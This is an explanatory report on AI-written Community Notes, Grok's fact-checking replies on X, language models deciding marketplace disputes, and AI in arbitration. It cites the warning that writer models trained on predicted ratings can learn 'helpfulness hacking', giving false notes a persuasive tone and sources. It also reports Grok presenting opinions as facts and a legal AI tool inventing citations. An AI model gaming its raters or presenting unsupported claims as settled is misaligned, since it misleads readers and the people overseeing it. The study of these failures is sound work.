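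One team therefore runs the rating system, sets the quotas and operates the most successful note writer. The team has published the writer's code, and the ratings are public, so outsiders can check for favouritism, but this safeguard works only if they do.

### Whether raters prefer AI notes

Raw comparisons of AI and human notes give conflicting results. R Street Institute found that AI notes earned "Currently Rated Helpful" (CRH) status about twice as often as human notes (18.0 percent against 8.9 percent), but the two groups covered different posts. For instance, many human notes warn of cryptocurrency scams, which AI writers rarely address.

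Li and Bakker compared AI and human notes more closely by running their own AI writer on Community Notes. Grok searched the web and X for evidence, and GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, decided whether a note was worthwhile and, if so, wrote it. From November 2025 to January 2026, this system published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. People wrote 1,332 notes on the same posts. The study used 108,169 ratings from 42,521 raters.

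Here the human notes came out ahead. They earned CRH status 18.02 percent of the time, and the AI notes 13.07 percent.

However, the AI notes tended to arrive later than the human ones. X released a post to AI writers only after enough users had flagged it, while people could write a note as soon as they saw the post. On the 814 posts that had both kinds of note, 66 percent of the human notes came before the AI ones. Earlier notes get more attention, and the median human note had 51 ratings, compared with 22 for the median AI note. Because the bridging algorithm lowers the scores of notes with few ratings, an equally good AI note would have been less likely to pass.

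Li and Bakker dealt with this in two ways. They first analysed individual ratings, which don't depend on how many others a note has received. On the scale from 0 to 1, politically neutral raters scored AI notes about 0.10 higher than human notes. The gap was almost the same among left-leaning raters, but only about 0.01 among right-leaning raters. Li and Bakker describe AI notes as doing better across the political spectrum, which is true of the averages. But a bridging system depends on approval from raters on both sides, and those on the right scored AI and human notes almost equally.

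They also recalculated the helpfulness scores using only raters who had rated every note on a given post. This left 13,721 ratings of 1,674 notes. Since the same people were now judging both kinds, the AI notes could no longer lose out by attracting fewer raters. They averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18, and the difference was statistically significant. The share that would have earned CRH status was also higher for AI notes, at 2.40 percent against 1.89 percent, but that gap could easily be chance. (Both shares are tiny because each note had lost most of its ratings.)

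This is good evidence that lateness explains the lower raw success rate, but it doesn't show that raters strongly prefer AI notes. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on one post, they rated the two equally 71.0 percent of the time, the AI note higher 15.8 percent of the time, and the human note higher 13.2 percent of the time. Raters may also have learned something from whichever note they read first, and the data don't record the order. But GPT-5-mini was a small model even then, so current systems may well do better.

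Raters credited AI notes with good sources more often than human notes (58.2 percent against 51.2 percent) and called them argumentative or biased less often (15.4 percent against 22.3 percent). The complaint that most set AI notes apart was that the note wasn't needed, which appeared in 36.6 percent of critical ratings of AI notes and 25.7 percent of those of human notes. Often the AI had treated a joke or an opinion as a factual claim. The R Street Institute describes an AI note that correctly identified a meme character's origin on a post that was only a pop-culture joke.

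### How much people still control

A note appears on X only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. Neither an AI company nor X's own note writer can get a note published by submitting it repeatedly. In this sense people have the final say, which is a stronger safeguard than a single reviewer approving a queue of drafts.

But people can only decide on notes they look at, and many notes get little attention. A note needs about 10 ratings to earn "Currently Rated Helpful" status. In June 2026, 54 percent of the notes stuck at "Needs More Ratings" had fewer than 10. R Street Institute identified 7,040 AI notes that had received too little review and estimated that 6,193 would have passed with enough ratings. The estimate is probably too high, since it assumes that the notes people ignored were as good as those they rated. Even so, many notes that nobody has judged to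 be bad stay off the site because too few people rate them.

Asking people to do more can worsen the shortage of ratings. In February 2026 X introduced Collaborative Notes, in which Grok drafts a note, people rate it and suggest changes, and Grok writes a new version. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) examined all 19,146 versions that existed by early May. The suggestions helped, and final versions scored higher on average than first drafts. But only 1.8 percent of collaborative notes earned Currently Rated Helpful (CRH) status, compared with 14.1 percent of other AI notes and 9.0 percent of human notes. The median collaborative note attracted five raters. Each revision counts as a new note and needs new ratings, but only 40.9 percent of the people who rated a first version also rated the second.

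Grok also selects which suggestions to adopt, and it used 37.7 percent of those that criticised a source and 1.2 percent of those that expressed a value judgement. This is a reasonable way to edit a factual note, though it limits contributors to advising an AI editor. The collaborative notes fill a gap, since 76.5 percent of the posts they addressed had no other note.

Raters can't read everything, so software increasingly chooses what they see. On the largest feed, the Community Writer submitted notes on only about one post in 76. Its models had ruled out the rest because they predicted either that raters wouldn't approve a note or that the post didn't need one. Raters never find out when these predictions are wrong. Human writers partly remedy this because they can write about any post.

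A deeper problem is that the models learn to please the raters. In 2025, Li and colleagues proposed training a writer model on predicted ratings, a method they called "reinforcement learning from community feedback". A model would predict how people with different viewpoints would rate a draft, and the writer would be trained to maximize the resulting helpfulness score. In the Community Writer, the specially trained Grok and the model that filters its drafts both learn from what people found helpful in the past.

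Li and colleagues warned that such training could lead to "helpfulness hacking". If raters reward a calm tone and a respectable-looking link, a model can learn to provide both even when the note is false. The bridging algorithm offers little protection, since people on the left and right can believe the same well-presented mistake. It also doesn't protect a true note that one side dislikes. For example, X would hide note B, on the fire budget, if right-leaning raters rejected the city's accurate accounts because they distrusted the mayor.

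Some evidence on accuracy is reassuring. Miller and colleagues cite research in which 97 percent of the notes examined on COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate, and *Needs More Ratings* cites work showing that notes and professional fact-checkers agree far more often than they disagree. But the vaccine study appeared in 2024, when people still wrote all the notes, and the studies of AI writers measure approval rather than accuracy. In Li and Bakker's data, critical raters called AI notes incorrect about as often as human ones (24.0 percent against 22.6 percent, a difference that could be chance). The AI notes had better sources and a better tone, but raters did not find them more correct.

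AI notes cited outlets with somewhat higher independent ratings for factual reporting, which counts in their favor, and a careful rater can follow the link. We lack a study that takes a random sample of the AI notes X has shown and has experts check whether they are true. Such a study would be well worth doing because AI now writes more than half of the visible notes.

### Asking Grok in the thread

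A reader who doubts the post about the mayor can reply "@grok is this true?" instead of waiting for a note. Grok will usually post an answer beneath her question, and nobody rates that answer before it appears.

Indicator's *Grok, is this true?* reports that this request was the most frequent message to the chatbot in the six months after X built it into the site. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) sorted 169,137 requests from spring 2025 by purpose. It classed 17.8 percent as attempts to verify something and 12.5 percent as debate, a category that included the question "Who is right?"

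Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) collected more than a million posts from threads involving Grok for *@GrokSet* and found that users often called on it as an "authoritative arbiter" in political arguments. One user asked it to choose between three Nigerian politicians on competence, capacity and credibility, and it named Peter Obi. Grok gave its choice much as it would give a fact, though no record could settle the question. *Grok in the Wild* (Mei, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) lists "advocate" and "adversary" among Grok's roles as well as "truth arbiter", so it may also take sides in some of the arguments it joins.

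*Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X* (2026) suggests that a correction seems less like a personal confrontation when a user attributes it to Grok, though the study doesn't claim that this prevents hostility.

In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) compared Grok with Community Notes on the same posts. They took a 10 percent random sample of requests to Grok from January and February 2026 that used phrases such as "is this true", and narrowed it to 29,294 posts that were still online and weren't replies. Grok's median response time was 59 seconds. Months later, only 3.3 percent of the posts had a visible note, and those notes had appeared a median of 7.3 hours after someone first asked Grok.

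A visible note reaches many more people than a Grok reply because it appears under the post itself. The median Grok reply in Bobek and colleagues' data had 44 views. But Grok's answer is usually the only ruling available to the person who asked.

Grok can also clear the author of a disputed post, which Community Notes can't do publicly. X shows only notes that call a post misleading, and AI writers can't propose any other kind. If the fire budget really had fallen by 40 percent and the mayor's supporters were calling the post a lie, a contributor could write a note confirming it, but X would never show the note. Contributors wrote 2,981 such notes on the posts that Wack and Warren studied. Where Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged 51.4 percent of the posts true.

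That figure describes Grok's answers, not how many of the posts were true. Readers often have little to check those answers against, because only 30.4 percent of them named a source or gave a link. Most of the rest referred vaguely to reports or searches.

Renault, Mosleh and Rand have published the main audit in several versions. In an earlier version, *@Grok Is This True?*, Grok's replies on X agreed with human fact-checkers on 54.5 percent of 100 posts, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0 percent of the time. A September 2026 version, which Wack and Warren cite, used 188 posts. In that version, Grok 3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9 percent of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3 percent of the time.

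Grok was about as good as a professional by this measure. But the professionals agreed with each other on fewer than six posts in ten, so agreement with them is a poor measure of accuracy. Grok 3 is also an old model now.

Comparing AI assistants with each other doesn't require an answer key. In the earlier version of the audit, Grok and Perplexity gave the same rating 52.6 percent of the time, and on 13.6 percent of posts one rated the post true and the other rated it false. Republicans were more likely to use Grok, and Democrats were more likely to use Perplexity. Wack and Warren found more agreement in 2026. They gave Perplexity a sample of posts on which Grok had reached a clear verdict, and the two verdicts matched on about four in five of the posts that Perplexity could resolve.

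Breaking news is harder to fact-check because reliable sources may not exist yet. In June 2025 Grok gave inaccurate and contradictory answers about the war between Israel and Iran, according to DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025), a study that Chopra (2025) reported in *Grok shows 'flaws' in fact-checking Israel-Iran war*. The study also describes a flood of fabricated footage and recycled images from other conflicts. People have the most reason to ask for a quick ruling at such moments, but Community Notes usually has nothing to show them yet, because raters must agree on a note before it appears.

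## Customer complaints and marketplace disputes

A marketplace holding $80 in a dispute over a cracked lamp has to give the money to somebody, even when the evidence is poor, whereas X can leave a Community Note at "Needs More Ratings" indefinitely.

Online dispute resolution (ODR), the settling or deciding of disputes through an online system instead of an in-person hearing, developed around such cases. Duncan, Leroni and Mahomed (2026), in *(A)I rest my case*, trace it to the late 1990s. They write that eBay's system, at its peak, processed about 60 million disputes a year, more than the US civil courts. Some ODR tools don't need to analyze the dispute. In automated negotiation, for example, each side secretly enters the amounts it would accept, and software checks for an overlap. According to Pawar and colleagues, researchers later trained classifiers to predict who would win eBay disputes,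 using 937 features such as the item's price and which side had escalated the case first. Language models can also process the text and photographs from both sides.

### From claim to payment

The buyer of the lamp starts by giving a reason for her claim. An ordinary form offers a list of categories, but a language model can ask her what happened and suggest one. The category matters because a marketplace's guarantee usually covers damage but not a change of mind.

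Morton describes an eBay buyer who ordered a men's large jacket and received a women's large. The buyer selected "not as described", but none of the AI assistant's follow-up reasons fitted, so the buyer picked one about size. The seller didn't accept returns and declined the request, and eBay closed the case in the seller's favour. Other users found that a buyer without photographs could press "Continue under seller's policy". In one user's test, this produced a return request with the reason "No longer needed", which a seller with a no-returns policy can refuse. The evidence is a handful of users' screenshots, so we can't tell how often buyers lose their protection this way.

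The seller replies next, and a model can draft either side's messages. PayPal requires buyers to try to resolve the problem with the seller before they file a claim. Dautner (2026), in *Payments entrepreneur strikes again*, interviews the founder of Findustry AI, which sells merchants an agent for fighting chargebacks, where customers ask their banks to reverse card payments. The founder names two clients, but his description of what the agent can do is a sales pitch.

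Both sides then upload evidence. A model can describe the photos, match them to the claims, and request any missing evidence, such as a photo of the box.

The software may now propose a settlement, such as letting the buyer keep the lamp and get $40 back. This is mediation as long as both sides can refuse. But if refusing means waiting three weeks for a person to open the file, many people will take the $40, so the proposal works much like a decision.

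If the buyer and seller don't settle, a model or an employee applies the returns policy and decides the dispute. Ordinary payment software then refunds the buyer or releases the money to the seller. A company can prevent the model from triggering this last step. Agoragentic, a small marketplace, uses Claude to review disputes but states that the model's recommendation can't trigger a refund to the buyer or a payment to the seller.

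### Who uses language models

The clearest evidence from a large marketplace concerns sellers' appeals against the marketplace itself. Du, Li and Huang (2026), in *Reviewing the Reviewer*, describe a system that has run on an e-commerce platform since January 17, 2026. They don't name the platform, but Li and Huang work at Amazon. When a seller appeals a restriction, one employee screens the appeal, and a second re-examines it if the first rejects it. The system, built on Claude Sonnet 4, is meant to reach the same decision as the second employee. It can approve the appeal, reject it or ask for more information. So far it has worked alongside the human reviewers.

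In its first 136 cases, the system matched the human reviewers' decisions 132 times. In three of the other four, it requested more information on appeals that the reviewers had rejected. In the fourth, it rejected an appeal that a reviewer had approved.

An earlier offline test suggests that letting a model ask for more information greatly improves its agreement with human reviewers. A model that could only approve or reject agreed with the reviewers 70.8 percent of the time. Agreement rose to 87.5 percent when the model had to tie each step to evidence and could ask for more information, and to 95.8 percent when it could also use structured records of earlier cases. These percentages match 17, 21 and 23 cases out of 24, so the test was probably very small.

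Companies have disclosed less about disputes between buyers and sellers. Amazon's cloud business sells agents that process refunds, but that doesn't establish who uses them to decide contested claims. ConductAtlas' *PayPal Buyer and Seller Protection* (2026) records that PayPal's terms let it decide "in its sole discretion" whether a claim is eligible. That clause doesn't specify whether a person or a model decides. DoorDash's screening of chat messages is a different task from deciding whether to refund a customer for a missing meal.

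The technology chief of Xianyu, Alibaba's marketplace for second-hand goods in China, said that the company had put an AI agent to work in several areas, including after-sales service (Fan, 2024, *Alibaba used goods trading platform ramps up AI efforts*). After-sales service could mean anything from answering questions to deciding claims. Alibaba's Taobao has also used human juries. The jurors are unpaid, experienced users with good credit ratings, and they can't communicate with the buyer or seller, according to the news site Sixth Tone.

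Duncan and colleagues write that companies increasingly use AI to resolve simple insurance claims without a human adjuster, though they don't name an insurer. In England, its use by public bodies is still only a proposal. Joanna Smith, a High Court judge, suggested in June 2026 that AI could decide simple cases such as parking disputes (Janes, 2026, *Judge Says AI Could Be Used To Decide Simple Cases*). There is no reliable count here of how often AI decides disputes. A company has little reason to announce that software rejects its customers' claims, so the lack of an announcement is weak evidence that people still decide them.

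### Tests on real disputes

The largest test, in *CyberJurors* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026), uses 6,000 real disputes from a second-hand marketplace. For each dispute, the marketplace picks 17 human jurors at random. They vote separately, and the majority decides who gets the money. Fourteen volunteers who had served as jurors supplied the cases.

The files are long, averaging 14 images each, and many resemble the lamp dispute. In one, the seller's video showed a vacuum cleaner charging normally before the sale, while the buyer's showed it on arrival with the battery at 2 percent and a light flashing. The jury found for the buyer.

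Fourteen language models, each working alone, matched the jury's verdict in 40.9 to 63.5 percent of the 2,005 test cases, with Gemini 3 Pro doing best. Sellers won 62.7 percent of those cases, so a program that always answered "seller" would have done almost as well as Gemini 3 Pro.

The models leaned towards buyers. DeepSeek-V3 had the starkest reported gap, in cases where the jury split nine to eight: its accuracy was 66.5 percentage points higher when the buyer had won than when the seller had. Let b be the share of narrow buyer wins in which the model named the buyer, and s the share of narrow seller wins in which it did so. Its accuracy was b in the first group and 1 − s in the second, which gives

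b − (1 − s) = 0.665, so (b + s) / 2 ≈ 0.83.

Averaged over the two groups, the model named the buyer about 83 percent of the time in cases that people found almost evenly balanced.

The test was unfair in one way because the basic prompt left out the marketplace's rules. Under those rules, signs of wear are normal for second-hand goods, and buyers who want to return something are expected to provide conclusive evidence. Without them, a model might well side with buyers too readily.

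Sun and colleagues then built a better judge step by step around Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model, and measured it on a separate set of 986 cases:

| What the model had | Agreement with the jury |
|---|---|
| The case file only | 54.2% |
| The marketplace's rules as well | 58.8% |
| Instructions to identify the issue and analyse both sides' evidence | 64.1% |
| A procedure for examining the evidence piece by piece | 67.3% |
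| Seventeen simulated jurors who discussed the case | 70.2% |
| Guidelines drawn from earlier verdicts | 72.5% |

Most of the gain came without the simulated jury, which multiplied the amount of text the model had to process by about 17. The complete system scored 72.9 percent on the main test. The human volunteers voted with the majority 80.3 percent of the time, but that figure is slightly inflated because each volunteer's own vote was one of the 17 that determined the majority.

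Newer models would probably score higher. Two of them gave very different results in a smaller test. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI* describes 99 disputes between customers and Lemon, a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange, over matters such as unauthorised withdrawals. Crowdsourced jurors had originally decided them through a company called Kleros. Given the same rules and instructions as the jurors, ChatGPT 5.5 ruled for the customer in three cases and Claude Opus 4.7 in 14, which was closer to the jurors' record.

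The next version, Claude Opus 4.8, changed 11 of the verdicts, ten of them in the company's favour. Lemon's win rate rose from 86 to 95 percent. In one of these cases, a customer disputed a charge of about $60 on a card that had been dormant since 2022, and Lemon produced no evidence that the customer had authorised it. The older version called this a strong case of fraud. The newer one also found Lemon's defence weak, but ruled that the customer hadn't proved the claim.

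So language models don't consistently favour consumers. Their decisions may depend largely on who has the burden of proof and how strictly the model applies that rule. Models favoured buyers in the marketplace test, where they had no instructions about the burden of proof, but customers nearly always lost in the Lemon test, where the models had decision rules. The cases also differed, so this explanation is only plausible. People who work for or help run Kleros wrote the article, and their recommendation to use panels of models would suit a company that organises panels.

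Tests based on published judgments have another weakness, because the judge has already chosen which facts to include. Pawar and colleagues used 104 car-insurance disputes from India's national consumer commission. They removed the decisions from the summaries they gave the models, but the remaining facts could still hint at the winner. In their worked example of a dispute over a stolen truck, GPT-4o-mini correctly favoured the owner. But it listed the insurer's admission of a careless inspection among the insurer's strong arguments, even though it hurt the insurer's case.

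### The platform's stake in the result

The marketplace that decides the lamp dispute has a financial interest in the outcome. It earns fees from the seller and wants the buyer to come back. If it pays refunds from its own guarantee fund, refusing this one saves it $80. These incentives conflict, and a marketplace that always favours one side will eventually drive away the other. But an occasional seller has much less influence than a customer who spends thousands of dollars a year.

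The conflict is sharper when the platform is a party to the dispute. Du and colleagues stress that their system never reinstated a seller whom human reviewers kept blocked, which protects the platform and its customers from fraud. The opposite mistake, leaving an honest seller blocked, harms the seller, and it happened once in the 136 cases. Any measure of safety should count both errors, since a system that rejected every appeal would also never reinstate a seller who should stay blocked.

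A platform can influence the results by choosing which model to use, without writing a biased instruction. If Lemon's managers ran old cases through two versions of Claude, they would learn that one of them found for the company 95 percent of the time. They could choose that version for its lower price or clearer prose, and customers would never know about the choice. The Wolters Kluwer article therefore proposes disclosing the model and version in each case, much as arbitrators disclose their identity and conflicts before a binding award.

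Outside review of a marketplace's decisions can be limited. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN 6195491*, a woman complained that an eBay buyer had kept her item and also received a refund. The ombudsman, a British official who rules on complaints about financial firms, found that eBay's marketplace business had made the decision to refund the buyer. The ombudsman could consider complaints only against eBay's regulated payments business, so couldn't examine whether the refund was right.

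Sellers may not even be able to present their side of a dispute. In *Three Amazon buyers returned nearly $3,000 of toys, seller says*, Rijo (2026) reports on a merchant with 17 years' experience who traced 70 percent of returns to four or five shoppers. Rijo writes that Amazon sellers have no channel for filing evidence of such abuse. By Fuller's test, a process without such a channel hardly counts as adjudication, whether a person or a model runs it.

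### Photographs that anyone can make

Walker (2026), in *Airbnb Host Tries To Scam Guest With An AI-Created Image*, reported that an Airbnb host tried to cheat a guest in October 2026 with an AI-generated picture of an overflowing toilet. The lamp's buyer could similarly ask an image generator to add a crack to the seller's own photograph. The seller could also generate a picture of a perfect lamp beside an open box.

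People faked evidence before AI, but they needed some skill or had to damage the item themselves. Convincing photographs are now easy to fake, so they should count for less as evidence. This also hurts honest buyers, who may have no other proof.

A better model of the same kind won't necessarily solve the problem. Sun and colleagues prompt their simulated jurors to consider whether either side has fabricated evidence, but a good fake may contain nothing suspicious. Du and colleagues warn that language models will assert that a document "appears authentic" without being able to check it. They propose making the model name the check that would settle the matter and state when nobody has done it. For the lamp, that check could be the carrier's damage report, or a live video with a code that the marketplace has just sent. Hidden watermarks, such as Google's SynthID, can identify some generated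 images, but an image without a watermark may still be fake.

Returning the item doesn't always help either. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN 5842713*, an eBay seller complained that his item had come back in worse condition and without a cable. The investigator concluded that eBay couldn't be sure what he had sent, or whether the buyer had returned the same thing.

### When a cheap decision is worth having

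A careful human review of the lamp dispute might cost nearly as much as the lamp. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a marketplace receives 100 claims for $80 each, and the buyer is right in 60 of them. Human review costs $60 per claim and is correct 95 percent of the time, while model review costs $1 per claim and is correct 85 percent of the time. The marketplace could also skip the review and treat every claim the same way.

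| Method | Cost of review | Wrong outcomes | Money to the wrong side | Total cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Refuse every refund | $0 | 60 | $4,800 | $4,800 |
| Refund everyone | $0 | 40 | $3,200 | $3,200 |
| A person decides | $6,000 | 5 | $400 | $6,400 |
| A model decides | $100 | 15 | $1,200 | $1,300 |

Human review is the most accurate method but also the most expensive overall, so without the model a sensible marketplace wouldn't review these claims at all. If the model is equally accurate for both sides, it wrongly refuses nine buyers and wrongly refunds six. Buyers do far better than they would with no refunds, and sellers do far better than they would with automatic refunds.

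For a claim worth V dollars, the person and the model cost the same when

60 + 0.05V = 1 + 0.15V,

which makes V $590. Above that, the person's extra accuracy is worth paying for.

The result depends heavily on the model's accuracy. If it were right only 63.5 percent of the time, like Gemini 3 Pro in the marketplace test, the total would be $3,020, hardly better than refunding everyone. Accuracy could also fall after launch if dishonest buyers discover that the model accepts generated photographs as real and file more claims. The sellers they target would bear most of the losses.

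The table leaves out the value of speed. In *Rushed Justice*, Hu and Lee (2025) used game theory to compare a fast system that hardly involves the seller with a slower one in which both sides take part. In their model, the fast system can encourage sellers to offer better goods and leave consumers better off, even when it decides disputes less accurately. This result is theoretical, and the process is still unfair to a seller who packed the lamp properly and never got to explain. With a language model, hearing the seller adds little to the cost, since the marketplace only has to include his reply and photograph in the prompt.

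## AI in arbitration

In arbitration, the parties agree, usually in their original contract, to let a private arbitrator decide their dispute, whereas a marketplace decides refund claims under terms it wrote itself. The parties can choose the arbitrator themselves or leave the choice to an institution. The arbitrator's award is binding, and courts will enforce it much as they would a judgment. The loser can ask a court to set aside (annul) the award, but the grounds are narrow and mostly concern the process, such as a biased arbitrator or a procedure the parties hadn't agreed to. In most countries, a court won't annul an award just because the arbitrator got the law wrong. So if an arbitrator uses AI, a court may review how the arbitrator reached the result without reviewing whether the result was right.

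### The AI Arbitrator, step by step

On November 3, 2025, the American Arbitration Association opened its AI Arbitrator to two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator can decide from documents alone. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) described it as the first tool that a major arbitral institution had deployed to generate awards.

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) trained its AI arbitrator on its own past construction awards and refined it with expert-labelled examples, according to *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). Faegre Drinker's *Use of AI in Arbitral Institutions* puts the number of training cases at more than 1,500. Like Meta's moderation models, the AI arbitrator may have learned the habits of the people whose decisions it was trained on. In construction cases, one such habit might be forgiving contractors' late paperwork.

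Suppose a tiler claims $60,000 from a builder for finished work, and the builder refuses to pay because a third of the tiles have come loose. Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), the case would go like this:

1. The tiler files the claim online, pays $2,500 and agrees to the AI process. The builder has ten business days to agree as well. If he refuses, the tiler gets her money back, and if their contract calls for AAA arbitration, the case moves to the ordinary version.
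2. The tiler submits her argument, evidence and legal authorities. The builder responds within ten business days, and the tiler has ten more to reply. Neither the AI nor the human arbitrator may consider anything outside these submissions.
3. The AI extracts the claims and summarises the exhibits and the law. Each side checks that the AI has understood its material.
4. The AI writes a summary of the whole case, with the key issues and a timeline, and both sides can comment. If the timeline dates the builder's first complaint to March and his email is from January, he can point this out.
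5. The AI analyses the key issues and drafts an award with brief reasons. A human arbitrator can edit the list of issues, comment on the analysis, and approve, change or rewrite any part of the draft before signing it.

If there is no counterclaim and nobody asks for more time, the rules allow 10 business days for the builder's answer, 30 for the submissions and 5 for the award. That makes nine weeks, plus the time for the parties' comments.

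The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* explains that the parties never see the AI's analysis or its draft. In a dispute over loose tiles, the builder can therefore correct a wrong date, but he can't answer a bad argument about whether the adhesive or the damp floor loosened them. He also can't compare the draft with the final award to see how much the human arbitrator changed, and the rules bar him from calling the arbitrator as a witness in a later court case.

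The AAA describes the service as "100% Human Judgment" and says a human arbitrator always decides the outcome. But under its rules the parties consent to have the AI make "a preliminary decision in the case". Both descriptions can be accurate, but the rule is more informative because the human arbitrator reviews a draft that already names a winner. She has at most five business days after the comments close to disagree with it, and people who check a machine's answers can come to trust them too much.

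The software also chooses the human arbitrator from the AAA's roster. The parties choose the procedure but not the arbitrator, though either party can have the arbitrator replaced by objecting on grounds such as bias.

### Savings and use so far

The AAA advertises cost savings of 35 to 45 percent and resolution 20 to 25 percent faster. Sinnott, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, reported wider AAA estimates of 30 to 50 percent for cost and 20 to 35 percent for time.

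These numbers are weak evidence so far. Faegre Drinker attributes the savings estimates to the AAA's early testing. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the system had not produced its first award by March 2026, so the estimates already circulating by then can't have come from finished cases. The AAA also doesn't explain what it compared the tool with. Dropping the hearing saves money whoever drafts the award, so the tool should be compared with a human arbitrator who decides the same kind of case from the same documents.

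The fee limits which disputes the tool is suitable for. It covers the AAA's administration and the human arbitrator's pay, and comes to about 4 percent of the tiler's claim. For the buyer of an $80 lamp, it would be far out of proportion to the claim.

Since March the AAA has opened the AI Arbitrator to commercial disputes as well as construction disputes. The AAA's description of the service doesn't include the number of cases or awards, so the tool may still be little used. Both sides must opt in, which is one obstacle to wider use. A builder who owes money often gains from delay, so he has little reason to accept a faster process after a dispute has started.

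The AAA has also adapted the software into the Resolution Simulator, for parties who want a prediction. One party uploads both sides' arguments and evidence and gets a simulated decision, with no human arbitrator and no award. The American Arbitration Association (2026) announced the simulator on March 4 for construction disputes. The law firm Dechert then expected its release in June. The American Arbitration Association's *Resolution Simulator* later gave an August release date and said it would cover commercial and construction cases, but not international ones. It is unclear whether the AAA met that date or how many lawyers have used the simulator since.

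The simulator can't be more neutral than the file it receives, although the AAA calls it "neutral by design". A tiler's lawyer, for example, will probably write a weaker case for the builder than the builder's own lawyer would. The simulator's output is advice to one party, and it may well be useful if the lawyer makes an honest effort.

The simulator could also give one side an advantage in a real case, because it uses the same reasoning as the AI Arbitrator, which drafts the award. The tiler's lawyer could test several versions of her argument on the simulator and file the one that wins most often. The builder could do the same, but only if he thinks of it and can afford it. The human arbitrator is the main protection against this, but she won't know whether either side has done it.

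### ARIHQ v. Santé Québec

Parties who use the AI Arbitrator know that software will draft their award, but the parties to a Quebec arbitration had no such warning. Justice Martin Sheehan of the Quebec Superior Court annulled their award on April 22, 2026, in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec*, 2026 QCCS 1360. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* calls this the first publicly reported annulment over AI-generated reasoning.

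Centre de santé Osman, which provides accommodation and care for adults, wanted about 1.2 million Canadian dollars in back pay from a Montreal health authority for services between 2019 and 2022. ARIHQ, the association that represents such providers, had negotiated a national agreement that set their pay and required written notice of any disagreement within 90 days. According to Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*, the disagreement arose in 2021, and ARIHQ gave notice nearly three years later.

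The health authority asked the arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, to dismiss the claim because it was made too late. He held a half-day hearing in July 2025 and dismissed the claim on August 8, without deciding whether Osman was owed the money.

Jeanniot still had to decide whether a contract can shorten the three years that Quebec's Civil Code gives people to bring such a claim. Osman and ARIHQ argued that it can't. Jeanniot ruled that the 90-day deadline was valid, but nobody could find an article he cited and attributed to a law professor, Frédéric Bachand, and three court decisions he cited didn't exist. Quebec's legal information service confirmed that an award he cited, *Arbitrage CHU Ste-Justine*, was also fictitious.

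According to Arbitration Matters' *Arbitrator's use of AI in award undermined arbitral process, justified annulment*, some references in the award led to real but unrelated decisions, and the award also repeated authorities that the parties had cited. But false references were the only support for Jeanniot's own legal analysis. Mayer Brown writes, less exactly, that an AI tool had invented every legal citation in the award.

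Osman and ARIHQ asked the court to annul the award on two grounds. They first argued that enforcing a 90-day limit was contrary to public order. Sheehan rejected this because, even if Jeanniot had misread the law, a court can't annul an award for a legal error.

They succeeded in arguing that Jeanniot hadn't followed the agreed procedure. Sheehan said that people who choose an arbitrator are entitled to a reasoned decision from that person. He also relied on the arbitrator's duty to keep deliberations secret, and on Canadian guidelines that forbid judges to delegate decisions to a computer program. He noted that law clerks may help a judge, but the judge remains responsible for the reasoning. Because invented sources were central to this award, he found it more likely than not that Jeanniot had given up part of his role as decision-maker. He didn't require expert evidence that AI had written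 anything.

Sheehan accepted that arbitrators may use AI for help with tasks such as research, document review, drafting and translation, as long as they remain personally responsible for the reasons. An award with a stray false citation, or one where the AI's part was "minimal or peripheral", could still stand. A court should consider how serious the failing was, how it affected the integrity of the process, and whether it could have affected the result. In this case, a party could reasonably think that Jeanniot might have changed his mind if he had checked his sources. Sheehan ordered the parties to appoint a new arbitrator within 60 days.

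Jeanniot later told *Global Arbitration Review*, in remarks quoted by Mayer Brown, that he had written the award himself from his own assessment of the facts and the contract, and had then asked a legal AI tool to add authorities. He admitted that he hadn't checked them.

If this is true, "delegation" is an odd word for what happened, because Jeanniot reached his conclusion himself and the software then supplied law to support it. The annulment still looks right, since an award's reasons should show the losing side why it lost, and these reasons depended on sources that nobody had read. But in that case the fault was a failure to check the sources, and a careless human assistant could have caused the same problem.

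The invented citations also revealed the arbitrator's reliance on AI. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* raises the question of how anyone could detect too much reliance without such obvious errors. A model that cited real cases accurately could have written the whole award without leaving the court any evidence of its use.

### LaPaglia v. Valve

An American case shows how hard it is even to bring such a challenge. John LaPaglia, a consumer, took an antitrust claim against Valve, which runs the PC games store Steam, to AAA arbitration. The arbitrator, Michael Saydah, found for Valve, and LaPaglia's lawyers received the award on January 8, 2025. Three months later, LaPaglia asked a federal court in California to set it aside (LaPaglia, 2025, *Petition to Vacate Arbitration Award*).

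The consumer accused the arbitrator, Saydah, of outsourcing his job to AI. According to Law360's *Consumer Wants Steam Award Axed, Says Arbitrator Used AI*, he alleged that Saydah had told the parties that he used AI to write articles and that he wanted to rule quickly because he had a trip to the Galápagos Islands planned. These alleged remarks are grounds for suspicion, but they don't establish that AI wrote the award, because an arbitrator could use AI for articles and still write his own rulings, even in a hurry.

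Reynolds, in *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award*, described the case as the first direct judicial test of whether AI drafting can undermine an award. But the judge dismissed the petition on December 9, 2025 (Law360, *Lapaglia v. Valve Corporation*, 2025), without considering the allegations about AI.

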